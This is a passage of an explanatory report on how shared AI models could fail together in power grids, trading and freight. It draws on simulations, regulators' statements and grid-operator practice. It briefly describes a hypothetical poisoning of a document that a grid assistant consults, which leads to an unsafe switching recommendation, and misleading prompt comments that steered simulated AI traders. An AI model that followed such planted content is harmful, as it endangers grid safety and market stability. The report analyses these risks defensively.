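A grid also can't rely much on market forces to make its controllers use different models. A firm has a reason to rank applicants differently from its rivals, because it can profit by hiring the people they overlook. A solar park owner who pays for an unusual model bears the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to others on the grid. High prices during a shortage would reward a plant that kept running when others failed, but perhaps not enough to justify that cost. For a similar reason, grid operators in several countries already have to require or pay for inertia.

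Kleinberg and Raghavan's result depends on two firms wanting the same candidate, but most controllers don't compete for anything. The result applies better to controllers that buy or sell, such as AI agents that book freight. The point about learning only partly applies, because an operator can try unfamiliar choices in a simulator without risking a real grid.

Physical systems can also use fixed rules to check commands, an option that employers mostly lack. Ghanem argues that using models from different vendors is weak evidence of independence, and that a fixed rule not learned from data is a better second check for the faults it covers. A rule that blocks any command to cut output by more than a set amount is unaffected by a language model's misunderstanding of voltage dips. The rule can still be wrong, and it covers only the dangers its designers thought of. If every plant uses the same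 rule, that rule needs the same scrutiny as a shared model.

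## Trading and freight: shared models that move a shared price

Traders affect one another through the price, much as regions of a grid affect one another through power flows that carry a disturbance from one to the next. Each sale lowers the price that other sellers can get, so copies of one AI model can influence each other in a market without exchanging a message. Two language models taking the same exam have no such link, because one model's answers don't change the other's questions.

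In simulated stock markets, some language models responded to a falling price by selling, which made it fall further. In a simulated freight market, most of the models chose the same trucking company at first, but they soon switched to others because its capacity was limited and its price rose.

### The fund losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses. They bought shares that their formulas ranked highly and sold borrowed shares that ranked poorly, so that the effects of a rise or fall in the whole market would roughly cancel out. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that the owner of at least one large portfolio of this kind had to close it quickly, possibly because a lender had demanded more collateral.

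To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the shares it favoured, which lowers their price, and buys back the shares it had borrowed and sold, which raises theirs. Any other fund with similar holdings loses on both. If that fund then reduces its own positions to limit its losses, it pushes both sets of prices further in the same directions.

Funds rarely disclose their holdings, so Khandani and Lo reconstructed the events by simulating typical strategies on past prices. In a later version, they identified two bursts of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also simulated a market maker, a trader who is ready to buy and sell at any time. The simulated market maker lost heavily that week but made money before and after (Khandani and Lo, 2011). They concluded that real market makers suddenly began withdrawing capital on 8 August,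 which left fewer buyers for the funds that were selling.

If this reconstruction is right, the first sale started a cascade of losses that spread to the other funds because their holdings were similar. This could have happened even if the funds ran different programs.

### When a fall in price causes more selling

Suppose that 100 identical AI agents own a share priced at $100. Each time the price falls, every agent sells 100 shares for each dollar of the fall, and every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by another 5 cents. A fall of $1 then leads to the sale of 10,000 shares, which lowers the price by a further 50 cents. In general,

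next fall = g × last fall

g = number of agents × shares each sells per dollar × price drop per share sold

If g is below 1, each fall is smaller than the last and the loop settles at

total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

If some outside event first lowers the price by $2, the outcome depends on the number of agents.

| Agents | g | Next three falls | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | $1.00, $0.50, $0.25 | $4 |
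| 180 | 0.9 | $1.80, $1.62, $1.46 | $20 |
| 200 | 1.0 | $2.00, $2.00, $2.00 | Continues at the same pace |
| 240 | 1.2 | $2.40, $2.88, $3.46 | Continues and speeds up |

In the last two cases the price keeps falling until the agents run out of shares or someone else starts buying. No agent has made an obvious mistake, and one agent's sales alone would hardly move the price.

The loop can also start to grow without any change in the agents. If other buyers withdraw, so that selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by 12 cents instead of 5, g rises to 1.2 with only 100 agents. The market makers' withdrawal in 2007 may have had this kind of effect.

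Using a variety of models helps only if the agents respond differently to the price. If 60 of the 240 agents bought after a fall as eagerly as the others sold, g would drop from 1.2 to 0.6 and the total fall would be $5. But 240 agents running many different models would be just as dangerous as identical ones if they all sold. If all 240 bought instead, g would be −1.2, so each correction would overshoot and the price would swing more widely every time.

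### Language models as traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 invented situations, which varied in recent price trends, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its true value. They removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value, then measured how strongly the rest was correlated between models. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, but whether a pair came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging any number of the models would remove only about half of a single model's variance.

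Some of this agreement may reflect sound judgement, because the remainder includes any sensible response to price trends and analysts' views. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. Its true value went from $100 to $120 and then to $90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models, so their agreement was useful as long as their information was good.

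In another version, every model received the same eight comments each round, all saying that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The misleading comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so this result is mainly evidence about the effect of a shared bad input. The comments misled models from both Anthropic and Google, so using two suppliers would probably not have helped much.

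In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how models respond to falling prices as well as to false news. They showed three models 108 snapshots of a shareholding, three times each. Half the snapshots included an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation.

| Model | Sold after the headline | Response to a falling price without the headline |
|---|---|---|
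| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% of cases | Did not trade |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the holding was already losing money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Bought in up to 67% of cases, but sold in up to 33% if the holding was already losing money |

The models mostly responded in the same way to the headline, but not to the price. Using a mixture of them could therefore weaken a loop in which falling prices trigger more selling, but it would do little against a convincing fake headline.

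Wang and Saxena put up to 800 agents with these measured responses into a simulated market. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Without agents, an outside sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the same sale lowered the price by at least 5% in 94% of runs. The Luna agents made no difference because they did not react to prices.

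A larger outside sale, modelled on the US "flash crash" of 2010, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. When those agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%.

The fake headline also caused the price to fall by at least 5% in every run with 300 or more agents, whichever model they followed. The price fell this far because the agents sell quickly, even though 400 of them together own no more shares than were sold in the smaller outside sale. Other traders in the simulation buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, so a steady sale should lower the price by roughly one dollar for every 80 shares sold per second.

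| Seller | Shares sold | Time | Shares per second | Fall by this rule | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller outside sale | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Larger outside sale | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | about 112,000 | 4 minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The agents' sales had a larger effect than the rule predicts, probably because they arrived in irregular blocks of 300 shares and the simulated price became more sensitive as it grew more volatile. Staggering the agents' decisions, a remedy that suits electric-car chargers, was not enough because four minutes was too short for buyers to absorb the shares.

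Other experiments had mixed results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a 2026 survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. But herding means following others, and models that ignore one another can still act alike if training gave them the same preferences. None of the studies in the survey measured herding among AI agents in live trading.

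### How a pause differs from inertia

In finance, a circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when a price moves too far. Wang and Saxena added a version of the rule that US exchanges use for large stocks. Their version keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

This rule never paused trading in 300 runs with the fake headline, because the average fell along with the price. For example, if the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, so the price has lost 8% without reaching the limit. With the larger outside sale, the rule paused trading about twice per run, and the total fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was 12.9% instead of 17.3%.

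A faster rule worked better. It froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually far within one minute, without waiting for a language model's decision. With 400 agents, this reduced the fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The rule also caused some false alarms, halting the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times in an hour without any shock.

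A stop-loss, which automatically sells a holding when its price falls to a set level, had the opposite effect. In 400 of 450 shocks, it made the price fall by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. A rule that instead stopped agents from trading after the same 3% loss kept them from worsening the price drop caused by either outside sale.

Inertia slows a change in frequency from the first instant but never stops it, whereas a market circuit breaker does nothing until the price reaches a limit and then halts trading. A grid cannot pause for five minutes as a market can, because customers keep using electricity.

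The closest thing to inertia in a market is its depth, the number of shares people can sell before the price moves by a given amount. Like inertia, depth slows price changes from the start. But buyers can leave when prices become volatile, as market makers apparently did in 2007, whereas a spinning generator provides inertia for as long as it is connected.

A pause also helps only if someone uses the time. Five minutes may be enough for a company to deny a false report or for new buyers to arrive. In the simulation, however, the agents' orders waited in a queue during the pause. If nobody cancels such orders, they can push the price down again when trading resumes.

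### What regulators have observed

The Bank of England has found little fully autonomous trading. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, it wrote that trading firms used AI with more autonomy mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. In November its Financial Policy Committee still considered AI agents to be in limited use in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

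The Bank's statements about shared AI behaviour are warnings about what could happen. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. A year later he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Seers (2026) reported that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

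The Bank wrote in the November edition of the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that many hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in government bonds. Market intelligence suggested that some had contributed to a rise in French bond yields by reducing their positions. The effects on other markets were limited, and the Bank did not attribute the episode to AI. Like the losses of 2007, the episode is evidence that similar traders can move prices together, but not that a shared AI model has done so.

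Retail investors may be adopting agents faster than banks are. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts at the broker Robinhood by September 2026. In their simulation, 300 agents with $9 million of shares were enough to cause a crash, but the simulated market was about as deep as that for a thinly traded stock. Real accounts presumably hold many different shares, so the size of the danger can't be judged from the number of accounts alone.

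The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has written 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. Business Quarter lists management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management among the areas they cover. A firm could do well in all of these areas and still have agents that sell at the same time as other firms' agents. The Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are working on Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios, to study this kind of collective behaviour.

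### Fifty shippers and one favourite carrier

A falling stock price can attract more selling, whereas a rising freight price normally discourages buyers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 companies that each had one load to send every day for 30 days. For each company, a language model ranked the top three choices from 20 trucking firms, or carriers. If the first choice was full, the company tried the second and then the third.

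Each model received the carriers' prices, customer ratings and sizes, along with its company's priority, such as low cost or reliability. Carriers changed their prices daily according to

new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (tons requested / capacity − 1)]

A carrier with requests for three times its capacity would therefore raise its price by 20%, up to a fixed maximum.

In the standard version, which used a GPT model, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the run. The three most popular together received 79% on average. When Ezaki and colleagues gave Claude and Gemini models the same carriers, both had the same favourite, a cheap and highly rated firm. The models had not copied one another, because there were no earlier choices to copy on the first day.

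The market then undid much of this agreement. After about a week, the three leading carriers' share had settled at 42%, compared with 18% if the companies had chosen at random. In one run, the original favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%, and its price reached the maximum within 13 days. This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 units and halved the companies' net benefit.

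Ratings did not lock newcomers out, although they can in human markets. Companies that could not get or afford the favourite carrier tried cheap ones with few or no reviews, and those carriers' ratings moved towards their true reliability. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 began with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews and ended the month at 0.84 after carrying 81 loads. Showing every carrier's true reliability from the start did not detectably change how concentrated the market became. However, reliability had no effect on deliveries in the simulation, so a company lost nothing by choosing an unreliable carrier.

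#### The market's rules or the models?

Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the first-day agreement comes from the models, but how long it lasts depends on the market's rules. In their account, the capacity limit spreads out the demand, and price changes determine how quickly this happens. When they made prices respond only a fifth as strongly, the favourite still had 41% of first choices on the second day, instead of 23%, but by day 30 its share was about the same as with the original price response.

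That test may understate the role of price, because prices still moved quickly even at the slowest setting. The average load weighed 16 tons, so 37 requests came to about 590 tons, but no carrier could handle more than 70 tons a day. At the slowest setting, a carrier with requests for ten times its capacity would raise its price by 18% in a day. A cleaner test would have kept prices fixed.

The choice of model also mattered more than the conclusion suggests. Under the same rules, and with all 20 carriers on each company's list, the top three carriers' final share was 51% with Gemini and 43% with GPT, but never above 31% with Claude. With GPT, longer lists also raised the share, from at most 31% with up to ten carriers to 40% with 15, mainly because the favourite carrier appeared on more companies' lists.

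Dividing the companies among the three models lowered the final share only from 46% to 41%, a difference that could be chance in so few runs. Giving the models each carrier's remaining capacity for the day cut the share to 29% and doubled the companies' net benefit, because fewer loads went undelivered and the first-day rush never formed. The same models now received different information, since the remaining capacity changed with every load.

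All 50 companies used the same prompt apart from their stated priority, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day agreement as an upper bound. Real companies would have different contracts, instructions and software, even if they used the same model.

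## AI in grid control rooms in 2026 and the safeguards proposed

In the freight simulation, a language model's ranking decided which trucking firm a company tried first. Grid operators have delegated much less. The best-documented case is CAISO, California's grid operator, where AI agents review requests to take power plants and lines out of service, but people make the decisions. As far as public accounts show, nobody yet uses one language model to control many separate power plants directly, but several operators using the same model could already receive the same bad advice.

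### What the agents in California do

Owners of power plants and lines need approval before they disconnect equipment for maintenance, because an outage that is harmless by itself may be dangerous while a neighbouring line is also out. CAISO reviews these requests for much of the western United States. It receives more than 500 new requests for generation and 200 for transmission each day, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, in which Khuhro, an executive at CAISO's software supplier OATI, describes a 2026 engineering conference. Reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

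CAISO now uses OATI's Genie system in its daily operations. One agent writes a nightly report that flags unusual requests, another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises an alert when conditions change. The nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority.

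In CAISO's own earlier description, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan also wrote that Genie's suggestions would be advisory. That was in 2025, when Genie was a prototype. The eight-minute figure comes from the supplier's report of CAISO's conference presentation, and it measures speed, not accuracy.

Genie's most serious error is failing to flag a dangerous request. Suppose 10 of a night's 500 requests contain a serious mistake, and Genie flags 50 requests, including 9 of those 10. Reviewers who read only the flagged requests do a tenth of the work but miss one serious mistake every night, even though they have final authority. If they read everything, they may catch it, but they save much less time.

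CAISO tested the agents one at a time in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Testing them separately makes it easier to find which agent is at fault, but it would not show how an error spreads between agents in the finished system, where they share context through a common coordinating program.

### Where software already acts alone

Before Genie, market-ready AI for grids was mostly used for customer chatbots, forecasting and other low-risk tasks, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), which describes a conference session sponsored by OATI. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power* (2025) says the software might eventually make real-time decisions about rerouting power, but CAISO has not announced this in its own account.

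Research systems also differ in whether they advise operators or act on their own. eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, advises human operators. Grid-Agent carries out its own corrections, but only on simulated test networks. At the 2026 conference, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described agents that check for overloaded lines, propose a remedy and test it with a conventional grid simulator. He also warned that language models invent data categories and sometimes fail to follow instructions.

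Other kinds of software have acted for years without a person approving each action. Programs trade the output of large batteries, and "virtual power plants" coordinate home batteries and car chargers at many addresses. These systems generally use forecasts and numerical optimisation rather than a language model. One company's platform can still control many devices, so they are closer than Genie to the example of 100 plants that shut down together. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* lists real-time load management, dashboards and decision support among the current uses of AI by US infrastructure operators.

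### How advice can synchronise people

A person who must approve every action can stop a bad recommendation, but operators in different control rooms may all approve the same one. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical attack on a grid operator's AI assistant. The attacker alters a document that the assistant consults, so the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator with little time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

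If 20 control rooms use assistants that consult the same document, all 20 could receive that recommendation. Suppose that this happens in 1% of situations, that each operator independently accepts the wrong advice with probability a, and that nobody makes this mistake otherwise. With q as the share of situations in which the advice is wrong, the correlation between two operators' mistakes is

r = a × (1 − q) / (1 − qa)

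Because q is small, r is almost equal to a. The correlation is therefore roughly the rate at which people accept bad advice.

| Chance that an operator accepts the wrong advice | Control rooms that act on it, on average | Chance that ten or more act on it | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | over 99.9% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 10 | 59% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.3% | 0.20 |

Sceptical operators thus make fewer mistakes and make them at the same time less often. But the calculation assumes that they judge the advice independently. If they all check it by opening the document the assistant cites, and that document is wrong, the check will confirm the error in every control room. A conventional grid simulation is a better check, as long as it doesn't use the same faulty data.

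The example probably overstates the danger on an ordinary day, since operators of different grids ask different questions. A shared forecast is more likely to cause them to make mistakes at the same time. CAISO is exploring a type of AI model that would forecast the spare capacity of every area it oversees as reliability coordinator.

Suppose that ten areas each expect a demand of 10,000 MW, and that a heatwave makes every forecast 3% too low. Each area is then short by 300 MW. An area could normally cover this with spare power from its neighbours, but they are short too, and the total shortage is 3,000 MW. If the ten errors were independent, with a typical size of 300 MW, some would cancel, and the total would typically be off by about 950 MW (300 × √10). In either case, a shortage arises without any machine acting, because people relying on the forecasts schedule too few power plants.

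CAISO is comparing these forecasts with older methods before relying on them. The conference panel advised validating such tools separately for each area, which is sensible, but separate records would not show that the ten errors fall on the same day.

### Sharing a model, a supplier or a blind spot

Two control rooms can share an AI model, a supplier or gaps in their data, and each of these overlaps requires a different remedy.

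| What they share | What can go wrong in both | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The same wrong answer to similar questions | A different model, or a check that uses no AI |
| Supplier or cloud | An outage, a faulty update or a server error | A second supplier, or equipment on site |
| Training data or technical standard | The same blind spot or misreading, even with different models | Data from elsewhere, and tests on cases that the records lack |

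When Claude had server errors in 2025, customers who reached the same models through other companies mostly avoided them, so the supplier belongs on a separate line from the model. The inverters at Blue Cut are an example of the last line, because many manufacturers had misread the same entry in a standard.

Genie is hard to place in this table because Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare its technology to the model behind ChatGPT but do not name its model, so outsiders cannot tell which other operators use the same one. OATI tailored the software to CAISO's past outages, vocabulary and procedures, and a version for another operator would presumably have different data. But OATI runs all its applications in its own data centres, so its customers share a supplier and a hosting network even if their models differ.

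Grid operators may not know which AI components they have in common. Thapa and colleagues write that tools for listing everything an AI system depends on are still immature. Two assistants with different brand names could run on the same model without their customers knowing.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, is exploring control-room tools that could run on a utility's own computers, using models with downloadable weights. That would protect a control room from an outage at a shared cloud service. But if many utilities downloaded the same model, they would all have its flaws, and each would get a correction only when its staff installed it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that developers of such models cannot ensure that users adopt updates.

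A common data standard has mixed effects too. The Pacific Northwest researcher recommended the Common Information Model, an open vocabulary for describing grid equipment, because language models make more mistakes when data is badly organised. An ambiguous definition in the vocabulary could cause errors in every tool that uses it. But an operator whose data follows a common standard can more easily switch suppliers or have a second tool check the first.

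### What the reports recommend

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They warn that a few widely used models could become single points of failure, and that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. They sort possible measures into four groups: those that prevent a shock, keep essential services running during it, restore normal service, or reduce vulnerability to the next one. Human oversight belongs to the second group and insurance to the last. They make no policy recommendations, and they found little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work for AI.

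*The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, addresses simultaneous failure more directly. It separates concentration, where organisations depend on a common provider, from correlation, where separate systems fail alike because of similar data, design or decision rules. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations. Organisations should trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers, make someone accountable and limit what the systems may do. They should also test whether they can override the AI, switch to an alternative and keep critical work going.

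The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The report usefully distinguishes concentration from correlation, but it gives no value of r for any real group of companies.

Correlation matters to Zurich because an insurer can cover many customers with modest reserves if their losses are independent, but not if one flaw makes them all claim at once. The report therefore treats insurability as a sign of whether a risk is still manageable. Early warnings would include rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions. Cueto cites a Reuters report that, by August, insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies applied to AI instead of adding exclusions.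 That is mildly reassuring, although insurers may have too few past claims to price a rare failure that affects many customers at once.

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that safeguards will become far more expensive once infrastructure companies depend on AI. They say these companies are repeating the pattern of US utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

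Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI itself depends on infrastructure, including electricity, water and telecommunications. This could matter most after a blackout, when staff restarting a grid might need an AI tool in a data centre they can't connect to until communications return. Backup generators would keep many data centres running, but not necessarily the connection to the control room, so staff would need procedures that work without the tool.

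### Limits and fallbacks

Several proposals would limit what AI may do. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for bounded autonomy because AI systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty have trouble with cascading failures outside their training. Thapa and colleagues recommend narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and a way to undo changes. They concede that evidence on AI failures spreading between infrastructure systems is sparse. Only 23 of the sources they coded covered such failures, while 65 covered how attackers might get in through data, models and suppliers.

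An operator that limits how much each AI controller can change its plant's output without approval would need to lower that limit as the number of controllers that might act at once grew. With a limit of 5 MW, 100 controllers could together change total output by 500 MW. On the earlier grid with 115 GW·s of stored energy, suddenly losing 500 MW would make the frequency fall at 0.13 Hz per second. This is a tenth of the rate when all 100 plants of 50 MW shut down, but with 1,000 such controllers the rate could return to 1.3 Hz per second.

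*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends backups that do not use AI. Its example is an aircraft whose landing gear must still come down by mechanical or hydraulic means if the AI system fails. This protects against a flaw in the model even when many aircraft share it, because each one carries its own backup.

A human fallback, by contrast, can lose capacity. If Genie failed at CAISO, reviewers would again have about 40 hours of work for each day of outages, a full working day for five people. CAISO's requests also peak in spring and autumn, when owners do most of their maintenance. If the operator had kept only enough staff to read flagged requests, it would face a backlog like Waymo's in San Francisco, though it would have more time to recover because it could postpone some maintenance. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually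 and leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene, so the usual staffing level is a poor guide to how well a control room would cope after several years of automation.

### What the rules require

North American control rooms must follow NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, which are binding in the United States. Khuhro describes compliance with them as a design requirement for AI tools. One of the standards, CIP-002, comes close to addressing how much equipment could fail at once. At a large power plant, stricter protection applies to shared computer systems that could affect units totalling 1,500 MW or more within 15 minutes. Another test covers a control centre that runs at least that much generation at several sites. Neither test combines the capacity of plants that have separate owners but use the same AI model, even if they total 1,500 MW, as thirty 50 MW plants with 30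 owners would.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or water, or in road traffic. A tool that only advises reviewers might not count as a safety component. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, allow for human oversight, and make the systems suitably accurate and robust. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

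The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to one system at a time. Its separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closer to addressing shared failures, because developers must assess risks that could spread widely across the EU, but the Act does not prescribe a test of how many infrastructure controllers would fail on the same input. Neither the Act nor the CIP standards require anyone to measure how often different operators' AI systems fail together, and none of the three reports gives a figure for this, so an operator could comply with both sets of rules and follow Zurich's advice without learning its r.

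Grid rules already contain a precedent for such a requirement. AEMO simulates the most serious credible loss in each Australian region, and after the South Australian blackout it proposed a procedure for flaws common to one type of generator. A regulator could give every operator the same set of recorded disturbances, have each run them through its own AI system, and collect only the actions and the megawatts involved. The regulator could then add up the errors for each disturbance, and operators would not have to reveal sensitive grid data to one another. The set would need to include rare sequences, such as six voltage dips in two minutes. Operators would have to repeat the test whenever the AI model changed, because the old result might no longer apply.
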